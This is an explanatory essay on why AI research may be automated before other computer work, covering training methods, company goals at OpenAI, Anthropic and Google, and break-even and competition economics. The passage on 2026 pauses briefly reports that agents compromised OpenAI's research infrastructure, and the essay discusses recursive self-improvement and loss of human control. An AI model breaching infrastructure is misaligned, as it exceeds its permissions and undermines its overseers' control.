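# Why AI research may be automated early: developer incentives and the abundance of code

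## What does it mean to say that AI research could be automated early?

AI research is the research and engineering that goes into building and improving AI systems. It includes choosing which experiments to try, writing the code for them, and running the large computing jobs that turn data into a working model. AI systems now do a good deal of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 they wrote most of the code inside the companies that develop them. Most other jobs done at a computer have changed less. Early automation is the idea that this gap will last, and that AI will do most AI research before it can do most other computer work. The order matters because AI research is the only occupation whose automation could speed up the automation of all the others.

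### What AI researchers do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. The first is coming up with an idea and judging that it deserves computing time more than a dozen rival ideas do. Suppose the idea is that a model would improve at mathematics if it were trained on more worked proofs. The second stage is designing the experiment, which means collecting the proofs, writing and debugging the code that mixes them into the training data, and choosing a test. The third is running the experiment. This may take a single command, or it may mean spreading a job over many machines and watching it for signs of failure, using rules of thumb and improvised repairs to keep it going. The fourth is interpreting the results, which includes working out whether the scores rose because of the proofs or because something else changed at the same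 time. The answer usually leads to the next experiment.

AI helps more with some steps in this sequence than with others. Coding agents, which write and run code over many steps with little supervision, are widely used by the people who build experiments, and models also generate some of the data that experiments need. Models can chart results and find patterns across runs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), and in some cases beat human experts. They also found little data on how well AI can monitor a training run.

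Many AI companies split AI research between two jobs. Research engineers write the code, fix bugs and keep experiments from crashing. Research scientists propose hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide who gets computing power. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) arrange these tasks as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmark for ideas or strategy, so progress in those areas could go unnoticed until quite late. The researchers interviewed by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected automation to begin with engineering. They disagreed about its pace, but all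 of them focused on software engineering in their predictions.

Many of the tasks lower on the ladder are short. Clark (2026) observes in *Automating AI Research* that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, might take a person a few hours. Choosing a research direction for the coming year is harder to divide into such short tasks. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

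It would be hard to tell whether AI was doing most of this work. Epoch AI's _Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) offers a first inventory of more than sixty tasks in six categories. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. The paper describes these ratings as quite subjective and the list as probably incomplete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states that there is no comprehensive list of AI research tasks and no record of which ones AI has taken over. The answer could also depend on whether AI's share is measured by number of tasks, working hours or importance. Even if AI did nine tasks in ten, the remaining one might still limit the pace of research.

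### How a model acquires an ability

The explanations for early automation depend on how developers train models, which they do in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous collection of text and code and learns to predict what comes next. The network is a program governed by a very large number of adjustable values called weights, and when it predicts badly, the training software adjusts them slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that pretraining involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that is not yet specialised for any task. Developers can filter the data and emphasise parts of it, but they do not teach abilities one at a time at this stage. The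 model tends to become good at whatever is common in the data, which includes a great deal of code from the internet.

In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can reflect human preferences, or it can be a verifiable reward, which a program computes without human judgement. The model learns nothing when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because the software has no better attempt to favour. Several people interviewed for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026) wanted tasks that the model already solves about 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks that the model can already do occasionally,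 and a model that has seen plenty of code in pretraining starts with an advantage.

Somebody also has to supply the tasks. A training environment packages a task with the tools to attempt it and a way of scoring the result. In a typical coding environment, the model receives a copy of a software project with a fault in it, edits the files, and is scored on whether the project's tests then pass. An office equivalent might ask the model to build a table of revenue by region in an imitation of Excel, then use a program to compare the table with a reference solution. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 a task. Imitation software costs extra, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as the workplace messaging service Slack. Developers can buy tasks for work such as bookkeeping, but they first have to decide that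 they want a model to be good at it.

### The claim and the reasons for it

Chan, Winter and colleagues write that AI research and development (R&D) "may well be automated before most other work". Their paper has more than twenty authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark. Some of them therefore know the work first-hand and are employed by companies that are trying to automate it.

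"Most other work" is too loose a comparison to test. It includes nursing and plumbing, where AI needs a capable robot as well as a capable model, so the claim is too easy to satisfy. Other work done at a computer is a harder and more interesting comparison. The claim is also about the order in which kinds of work are automated, so it could be true even if AI research wasn't automated until 2050, as long as law and accounting took longer. It would be false if AI mastered all of them in the same month. Chan, Winter and colleagues also tentatively extrapolate that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, but either prediction could be wrong while the other is right.

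Automating programming would not be enough to automate AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, has separate milestones for the full automation of coding and for AI that far outdoes the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Automated AI research lies somewhere between the two and has not been achieved. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate it. Definitions of AI research also differ in how much they include. Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of better chips, but a chip factory is a poor candidate for early automation. The claim that AI research could be automated early is plausible only for the part of the work that consists of software, data and experiments.

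Chan, Winter and colleagues give four reasons why AI research may be automated early, all in one sentence and without citing evidence. They say that AI research is mainly digital, that it has many clear measures of success, that automating it would give a company a major edge over its competitors, and that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work and unmatched expertise in it.

AI research may be automated early partly because its materials are digital, but a stronger reason is that they can be run. Working digitally distinguishes AI research from chemistry, where somebody has to handle physical materials, but not from accounting or translation. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, notes that the materials of computational fields are already digital, executable and replayable, so a single program can propose a change, make it, run it and measure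 the effect. A legal contract is also digital, but nobody can run it a thousand times overnight to see which clause fails.

AI research has some clear measures of success, but they cover only part of the work. A training run produces a score for how well the model predicts text, and benchmarks produce many more scores. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) objects that evaluations built on such scores cover only narrow tasks, whereas in much research success is not immediately clear and people have to backtrack or try something unconventional. This objection is strongest for high-level decisions about what to work on, because a program can check whether a change made training faster but not whether the team should have been working on speed.

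The competitive edge explains why a company would try to automate AI research, but not whether it would succeed. Familiarity with the work is also partly about motive. Toner and colleagues note that AI companies' staff know their models' strengths and can choose tasks to suit them, and that AI research is the use they most have in mind when they develop and test a new model. The companies can also record their own operations in detail, but they don't own the data on how an insurer or a hospital runs. The workshop's report therefore describes a strong form of early automation as conceivable, in which a company automates all of its own research but still lacks the data to make the resulting systems useful in other fields.

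### Five possible causes

The four reasons mix facts about the work with facts about the companies. Separating five possible causes is useful because a change in circumstances would affect them differently.

The most obvious reason AI research may be automated early is that developers want automated researchers and direct people, computing power and money toward building them. They could choose not to. Revenue is a separate cause that pushes the same way. A company with no interest in automating its own research would still build a coding agent if customers paid well for one, and research would benefit because so much of it is coding. Developers can choose how far to pursue that revenue, though they don't choose what customers will pay for.

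AI developers only partly control the supply of training data. Programmers and scientists were publishing code and research papers long before anyone trained a model on them, and there is more of this public material for programming than for, say, negotiating a lease. But developers can also commission or generate data, so a shortage partly reflects how much they have been willing to pay so far.

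How easy a result is to check depends mostly on the kind of work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this as measurable, using the cost of verifying a result and the time it takes to learn whether it was right. That time is milliseconds for an error reported by a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) and years for a venture capital investment. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, regards verifiability as the best predictor of what AI will learn to do well, because it determines how far a model can practise (quoted in Willison, 2025). Spending money can make some work easier to check, as the imitation of Excel shows, but it can't reveal today whether a start-up will be profitable in 2033.

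Inherent difficulty, the last of the five, is the amount of training effort an ability would need, regardless of who supplied it or why. It depends on the work itself and on the training methods of the day. Ease of checking contributes to it, since practice takes less effort when attempts are easy to score, but there may be other factors, such as how long a task runs before a mistake shows. Anyone can observe how fast a compiler responds, but difficulty as a whole has to be inferred from the training effort and the resulting ability, and developers publish little about the effort.

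### Easiest, or most worked on

AI research might be automated first because it is the easiest computer work to automate, or because developers have worked on it the most, and the same history fits both explanations. Daniel Paleka's *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) makes the clearest case for the second explanation. Paleka argues that every serious competitor is trying to automate one job, AI research, and that the only competent agents of 2025 were coding agents because "the industry is small and cannot have too many priorities". If so, a part of AI research that AI still can't do after so much effort is probably hard, whereas AI may fail at a teacher's work perhaps only because nobody has tried very much to automate it.

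The two explanations imply different outcomes if developers change their priorities. Suppose the leading developers moved half of their environment budgets and staff from coding to insurance claims. If coding leads because developers put more effort into it, models should improve at claims about as fast as they once did at coding, and coding's lead should shrink. If coding leads because it is easier, the same spending should bring much less improvement at claims, and coding should stay ahead on a reduced budget. Paleka expects a shift of this kind once AI research is automated, and so predicts that automation will reach researchers gradually and reach teachers and novelists later and more abruptly. If ease explains the order, there is no reason to expect that abruptness, because the other jobs would still be hard to automate when developers turned to them.

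AI developers' priorities are already shifting a little. Barber and Denain report that mathematics and coding came first in reinforcement learning, and that office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, are now a major area of growth. But this shift is a poor test of whether AI succeeds at a task because the task is easy or because developers worked on it. One founder of a company that builds training environments told Barber and Denain that AI developers favour work that is valuable and quantifiable. If developers put more effort into work that is easy to score, the easiest work and the most worked-on work will largely be the same, so either explanation could account for success at expense reports.

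Whether automation comes early may also depend on the research task. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop suspected that the research tasks AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to describe and assess. If they are right, AI took over engineering tasks early because they were easy, and developers' efforts have not yet shown that choosing research directions will follow. AI could then do most of an accountant's work before it could do most of a research scientist's.

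A cleaner test would be a case where a developer changed course for reasons unrelated to how easy the work is to automate, and there may be one. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a running list of AI milestones, reports that Anthropic "deliberately limited" two skills while training a recent model, holding them at about the level of its Claude Opus 5.5. The skills were improving the design of language models and speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips, both among those that most directly accelerate AI development. If the report is accurate, a developer can choose to hold back part of AI research while a model's other abilities advance. That would not show that the same developer could automate bookkeeping sooner just by choosing to.

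## Do AI companies aim at automating their own research?

Whether developers' choices explain which work is automated first depends partly on what they are trying to build. OpenAI has said it aims to automate AI research and has set dates for doing so. Anthropic describes such automation as a stage its work may reach, and one close reader of its investor filing calls it the company's core business plan. The evidence about Google is mostly press reports about a coding team and a co-founder's hopes for it.

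### OpenAI's two deadlines

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an October 2025 livestream that the company aimed to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described the researcher as AI that could handle entire research projects on its own.

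OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had met the first deadline, for a research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is now March 2028. That system would work under human supervision on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). OpenAI introduces these plans with the words "We aim to safely build", so there is little doubt that automating AI research is a goal.

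The intern is a modest version of automated AI research. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The definition leaves people in charge of choosing the tasks. By OpenAI's count, people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. People could still do much of AI research with an intern of this kind. The March 2028 goal comes much closer to automating most of that research.

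OpenAI wants to automate research partly to make advanced AI cheaper and partly because a system that can do AI research could also work on safety. But it says these reasons don't settle whether it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one, and admits that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely. The same weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Pachocki's appeal was about how fast companies should go, and OpenAI didn't change its target date.

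### Anthropic and "closing the loop"

Anthropic's fullest account of the subject is *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide work at the company into stages. People first typed code on laptops, then copied snippets from chatbots, then used coding agents, and now use agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. In a future stage, which Favaro and Clark call "closing the loop" and date "20XX?", agents would build and train models themselves, and Claude could continuously improve later versions of Claude.

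Favaro and Clark mostly make predictions rather than describe plans. They say that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. Based on their evidence, the most likely outcome is that AI does much of the development while people still set research directions and judge results. They find it plausible that AI systems will build their own successors, and unlikely that progress will stall. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Clark as giving a chance of more than 60 per cent that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Making this forecast doesn't mean he wants it to come true, but Anthropic is one of the few organisations that could bring it about.

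Anthropic seems to have been more direct with investors. On October 26, 2026 it filed an S-1, the document a US company files with regulators before selling shares to the public. The cover of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, which does not require automating its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the document that the core business plan is to close the loop, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is a commentator's summary, and it goes well beyond what Favaro and Clark wrote in June.

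A filing usually deserves more weight than a blog post, because US law makes companies liable for misleading investors. But companies also fill their filings with warnings, since shareholders find it harder to sue over disclosed risks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, including the risk that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. The claim about losing to rivals may be partly such a warning. A business plan, however, describes what a company intends to do, so if Mowshowitz has summarised it correctly, Anthropic intends to automate its research and does not merely expect to.

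### Google and other developers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was automating parts of AI research before OpenAI announced its deadlines. In May 2025 it introduced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for improving algorithms. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that AlphaEvolve's uses include improving the training of the models it runs on. This work falls well short of a plan to automate all of AI research.

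Google's co-founder Sergey Brin regards better coding as a step toward AI that can improve itself, according to heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*. The Information, a technology news site, reported in spring 2026 that DeepMind had formed a special team to improve its models' programming. Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, are directly involved. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* names the team's leader as Sebastian Borgeaud, who previously ran pretraining for Google's Gemini models. The team works on long tasks, such as writing software from scratch.

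Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* also reports, citing The Information, that Google is putting more emphasis on models that write code for its own use, which means training them on Google's code. That use isn't necessarily AI research. Google's engineers also maintain a search engine, an email service and many other products, and they could use the models mostly for those.

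The Decoder, heise online and Capital Brief all rely on The Information, so they count as one source. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) draws separately on unnamed current and former employees and executives. It describes leaders anxious about falling behind and an effort to unite some of Google's coding projects, partly to take advantage of a surge in customer interest. Google's attempt to catch up in coding is therefore well supported. The evidence that Brin hopes for self-improving AI comes from The Information's report, while Bloomberg describes a commercial motive.

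Some smaller organisations have explicitly adopted the goal. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Sakana AI, a Japanese research organisation, has launched an RSI Lab, short for recursive self-improvement. None of this evidence covers xAI or the leading Chinese developers, whose aims may differ.

### Staff, projects and computing power

A stated goal affects the order of automation only if a company moves people and computing power toward it. OpenAI made such a move in March 2026. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told employees that the company would pause "side quests" and focus on coding and business users. On March 24, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, its video-generation app, and scale back its plans for shopping in ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) attributes its account of the speech to CNBC, while Quartz's *OpenAI's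 top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* draws on The Wall Street Journal. Because OpenAI itself announced Sora's closure, the evidence for the shift doesn't depend on leaks from a staff meeting.

The reported motives were mostly commercial. Simo called Anthropic's recent gains a "wake-up call" and wanted OpenAI to "nail productivity", particularly for business customers. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI closed Sora to move resources into more profitable investments. The closure also freed computing power for other models, according to The Decoder. Better coding agents would help OpenAI's researchers too, but a company with no interest in automating research could have made the same cuts.

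A more direct claim comes from a weaker source. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* relays a report by MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had refocused its entire research operation on the automated researcher. "Entire" is probably an exaggeration, because OpenAI reassigned the Sora team to robotics and to world models, which learn to simulate how an environment changes. If the claim were literally true, it would be the best evidence that the goal determines how OpenAI assigns its staff.

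Anthropic's spending is weaker evidence of its aims. By early November 2026, the company had committed to $895.4 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The same chips can be used to train models, run experiments or answer customers' questions, and the total doesn't show how much is for each use.

Anthropic's experiments on its own models are more specific. Whenever it releases a model, its staff test how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI system. In April 2026 they published a trial in which Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment, using about $18,000 of computing power. Anthropic clearly has people working on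 automating research, but a company that feared automated research would want to run much the same tests as an early warning.

### Other products and the 2026 pauses

OpenAI's other projects make it hard to describe the company as single-minded. Only weeks after the speech about side quests, Simo announced that OpenAI was buying the talk show TBPN (Axios, *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, 2026). The company was still testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’* lists other ventures, including consumer devices, a health product, a jobs platform and a robotics programme. It also notes that Anthropic, often treated as the coding specialist, offers Cowork, an agent for other kinds of knowledge work. Advertising and office software can pay for research, but Paleka's premise that the industry cannot have too many priorities fits OpenAI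 poorly before March 2026 and only somewhat better afterwards.

OpenAI also interrupted its own training in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other research continued, but the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. By accepting that delay, OpenAI showed that it was not pursuing automated research as fast as possible regardless of the risk.

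A later restriction affected OpenAI much less. On August 7 it tightened security around Astra, one of its model classes, because preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. Over the following week the computing power allocated to Astra fell by a further 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline. These figures imply that total computing power for the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI concludes that restricted computing power will naturally flow into other research.

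Pauses are better evidence about the speed of AI progress than about which jobs developers want to automate first. When a developer suspends reinforcement learning on a model, the model stops improving at bookkeeping as well as programming, so the pause may delay automated research no more than it delays the automation of other jobs. The same is true of the coordinated slowdown Anthropic discussed in June, when it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. The limits Anthropic reportedly placed on two research skills are more relevant to the order of automation, because they held back AI research in particular.

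### What companies leave out

AI companies do not publish how they divide training effort among programming, AI research and other work. OpenAI's September disclosure is unusually detailed. It breaks down computing power by class of model and sorts the work that researchers give to agents by type of research task, but it doesn't give the share of training that went into making models better at research. OpenAI can evidently track its allocation of chips from week to week, so it could probably disclose more. The company says it weighs transparency against the need to protect security and proprietary information.

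Companies may exaggerate their ambition in what they publish. Transformer observes that their valuations depend on investors believing they have a technical edge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that the June essay appeared as Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, prepared to sell shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* raised the possibility that the essay was bluster. But companies also have reasons to understate the goal. Talk of AI that builds itself could alarm regulators and cautious shareholders, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the dangers in its S-1 to sound like a normal company. The two incentives don't necessarily cancel out, but they make it unsafe to dismiss every statement as marketing.

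The companies announced their goals too late to explain why coding pulled ahead in the first place, unless they had held those goals privately for some time. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, eight months before Altman announced OpenAI's deadlines. The goals could still help to explain why coding stays ahead. OpenAI and Google put more effort into coding in 2026, in large part because Anthropic's coding tools had done so well, so some of the effort that now goes into coding is a response to AI already being good at it.

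## Why would a company automate research before other work?

A company that hopes to sell AI for accounting, teaching and legal work might still do best to automate AI research first, because automated researchers would help it build everything else faster. The company would give up early results on other jobs in return for quicker ones later. This would be a bad investment if the speed-up were small, or if competitors got the benefit without paying for it.

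### The argument since 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," he wrote. He considered the job fairly straightforward and noted that people can do all of it on a computer. He added that several of the field's big advances had been simple, and that one came from fixing a bug. He expected that once AI could do this job, it would quickly remove the limitations that still kept it out of other work, including robotics.

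Aschenbrenner explains in a footnote that AI researchers find it natural to train models to do their own job because they know it very well. He says they also have "huge incentives" to do so because it would speed up their research and strengthen their company's position. He expected AI to progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027, and at least ten times as fast by 2028 or 2029. He also had a financial interest in rapid progress. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched the essays alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that roughly matches people at intellectual work.

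*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, illustrates the argument with a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company concentrates on models that speed up AI research because it wants to stay ahead of China and its American competitors. In January 2027 it keeps its best model to itself, partly to focus on its own research. It fully automates coding in March. It doesn't sell a cheap AI that can do remote office work until July, after competitors have released systems nearly as good as the one it had in January.

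OpenBrain's priorities are invented, so *AI 2027* is not evidence that companies behave this way. Nor are those priorities the only cause of OpenBrain's success in the scenario. A footnote attributes the models' skill at research partly to the company's own code, which makes good training data, and partly to how easily a program can score code. When the scenario was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025, they pushed back their forecast for fully automated coding by a year and a half.

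Paleka divides the history of AI training into three phases in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*. At first, developers chose each ability deliberately, by training a model on a particular dataset or even writing code for a particular task. From 2019 to 2023, they trained models on broad internet data, and the models improved at almost everything without anyone choosing what. Developers are now choosing which abilities to improve again, because they rely on carefully sourced data and on training environments. Paleka expects that reinforcement learning will eventually start to improve models at tasks nobody trained them on, but less than pretraining did, because the remaining abilities are more specialised and less related to one another.

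From this history, Paleka predicts that automation will reach other jobs late but abruptly. Companies would concentrate on research until more effort no longer makes them much faster, then turn to everything else with far better tools. Until then, Paleka expects a year or two in which public models are much worse at tasks unrelated to research than they could be, because the most talented staff are working on abilities that help research.

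Paleka thinks companies have little reason yet to automate other work, unless doing so brings in revenue or attracts investors and staff. That exception is broad. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described a supply chain of firms building environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. AI developers were therefore already deliberately working to automate office work.

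It is also doubtful that the change would be abrupt. Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton University, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim is about jobs, whereas Paleka's argument is mainly about what models can do, so both could be right. For example, a model might become good at teaching within a few months, but schools might still take ten years to change how they use it.

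### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows when research is worth automating first. Suppose that a company needs T years, at today's pace, to automate another job, such as bookkeeping. It could instead spend c years automating research, making no progress on bookkeeping in that time, and then work m times as fast. Going straight to bookkeeping takes T years. Going through research takes c + T/m years, which is shorter when

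T > c·m/(m − 1).

If automating research takes one year and doubles the company's pace, the break-even point is two years. A four-year bookkeeping project would then take three years in total, but an 18-month project would take 21 months. If automated research makes the company only 20 per cent faster, so that m is 1.2, the break-even point rises to six years. No speed-up can bring it below c, so a company that could automate bookkeeping within a year would finish later if it spent a year automating research first.

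Most AI companies want to automate many jobs, which makes automating research first look better, because they do it once and every later job benefits. Suppose ten jobs would each take a year, one after another, and m is again 1.2. Automating research first brings the total down from ten years to nine years and four months. But the company would finish the first five jobs later than if it had started with them, the sixth at the same time, and only the last four sooner.

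The example exaggerates the choice, because a real company can work on research and bookkeeping at the same time. It also treats T as known. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that it is naive to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. If that is right, buying more bookkeeping environments won't help much, T is long, and a company may have to solve the learning problem through research anyway.

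### The case for ordinary work

Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil make the opposing economic case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argue that automating ordinary labour would create the most value because the economy spends the most on it. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research and development.

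Their growth figures also support this. Labour productivity in the United States rose by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. Official statistics attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to privately funded R&D. Barnett and Erdil double this to allow for public research, which brings R&D's share to only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest from factors such as better management and learning on the job. They also estimate that a 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, probably around five times the effect of a 1 per cent increase in R&D.

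Companies also have a reason to automate office work before research, because a firm that makes a discovery keeps only part of the benefit. Other firms learn from it, and customers get better products at lower prices. By contrast, a firm whose AI processes invoices can charge for that work. Barnett and Erdil therefore expect AI companies to earn more, for the foreseeable future, from agents that browse the web, operate commercial software and do standard office tasks than from "Nobel Laureate"-level models that assist researchers in fields such as biology. They also doubt that research will be easy to automate, because so much of it involves more than abstract reasoning.

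This is a strong argument against expecting most of AI's value to come from scientific discoveries, but a weaker one against automating AI research first, because Aschenbrenner and Paleka see automated research as a way to automate all other jobs. If ordinary labour is worth 20 times as much as research labour, a company gains a great deal by automating it sooner, and automating research first might still be the quickest way to do that. The growth figures also average over every kind of R&D, from drugs to cars, but better AI, unlike a better drug, speeds up the automated researchers who work on it. Barnett and Erdil recognise this difference, so their case against automating research first depends heavily on their claim that a shortage of computing power would soon limit this speedup.

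*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response to Barnett and Erdil, questions whether total pay is the right measure, pointing out that AI researchers earn very high salaries. If the first automated workers are expensive to run and companies can't run many of them, companies will make the most money by using them to replace the most expensive people. Bookkeepers earn far more in total than AI researchers, but a company with few chips to spare should care about what an hour of work is worth.

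But scarce chips also make research more expensive. Clark reports that Patel suspects computing power will cost more as models improve, because a company could earn something like an engineer's wage from a chip that can do a software engineer's work. A company that uses the chip for its own research gives up that income. High salaries are therefore a reason to automate research first only if the research is worth more to the company than what customers would pay for the same computing time.

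### Competition and copying

Barnett and Erdil argue that the private return on research is smaller than the social return, because a company keeps only part of what everyone gains from its discoveries. Competition can reverse this. If a company's automated researchers put it six months ahead and half of a rival's customers switch to it, the company's revenue rises sharply, even though the customers gain only a slightly better product. Statistics on national output leave out most of that private gain because the rival's sales fall as the company's rise.

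Governments may also favour research for reasons other than growth. The response to Barnett and Erdil argues that automating AI research, chip design and cyber operations would add more to a country's power than automating ordinary work, even if automating ordinary work added more to its economic output. Military rivalry could then lead governments to prioritise those fields. This would affect a company's choice only if the government offered money or applied pressure.

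A research lead is worth much less if rivals can copy the methods behind it. In the earlier example of a four-year bookkeeping project, one year of research doubles the pace, so the company that automates research finishes in three years. If a rival spends that first year on bookkeeping and then immediately copies the company's methods, it can do its remaining three years of work in 18 months and finish six months ahead of the company that paid for the research.

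The company that invested finishes first only if its rivals take longer than c/(m − 1) years to copy its methods, which is one year in this example. The larger the speed-up, the less time the company needs to keep those methods secret. If research made it five times as fast, three months would be enough, but if research made it only 20 per cent faster, it would need five years. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. With a one-year investment, a nine-month lead is long enough only if the company becomes more than about 2.3 times as fast.

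AI companies have trouble keeping secrets. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff live with people from other AI companies, and many of its methods are simple enough to pass on in conversation. OpenBrain keeps its best model private, which makes the model harder to copy but also means that nobody can buy it. Each company would rather let another pay for the research if it could easily copy the results, but it couldn't safely wait if copying were hard.

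### How large the speed-up could be

The calculation depends most on m, which measures how much sooner the company automates bookkeeping and may be much smaller than the speed-up in research. *AI 2027* distinguishes progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability, from growth in computing power itself, and estimates that each provides about half of AI progress. When OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast, AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast, because the company's supply of chips grows at the normal rate. The same rule also greatly reduces the scenario's smaller speed-ups.

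| Speed of algorithmic progress in *AI 2027* | Overall speed, if chips provide half of progress | Break-even after one year of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (early 2026) | 1.25 times | 5 years |
| 3 times (January 2027) | 2 times | 2 years |
| 4 times (March 2027) | 2.5 times | 1.7 years |
| 10 times (June 2027) | 5.5 times | 1.2 years |

Some of the work of automating bookkeeping may not speed up at all. An AI company would have to persuade businesses to share their accounts and find out how each of them handles disputed bills. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to office work: if people still have to do a fifth of the work, AI can make the whole no more than five times as fast. Likewise, if the tasks that don't speed up take half of the bookkeeping project, m can't exceed two, however good the automated researchers are.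 Nobody knows the real proportion. The published estimates come from studies of how people spend their time now, rather than the minimum time the work requires of them.

Barnett and Erdil's strongest objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Of the kinds of software they compared, AI improved fastest, and its computing power for experiments also grew fastest, each by about three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though it doesn't show how far more thinking could replace them. As a rough guide, they use American factories, where extra workers can only partly make up for a shortage of machines. If thinking were as poor a substitute for experiments in AI research, the loop in which AI improves AI would stall before software became ten times as efficient. They say they know of no good estimate for AI research itself.

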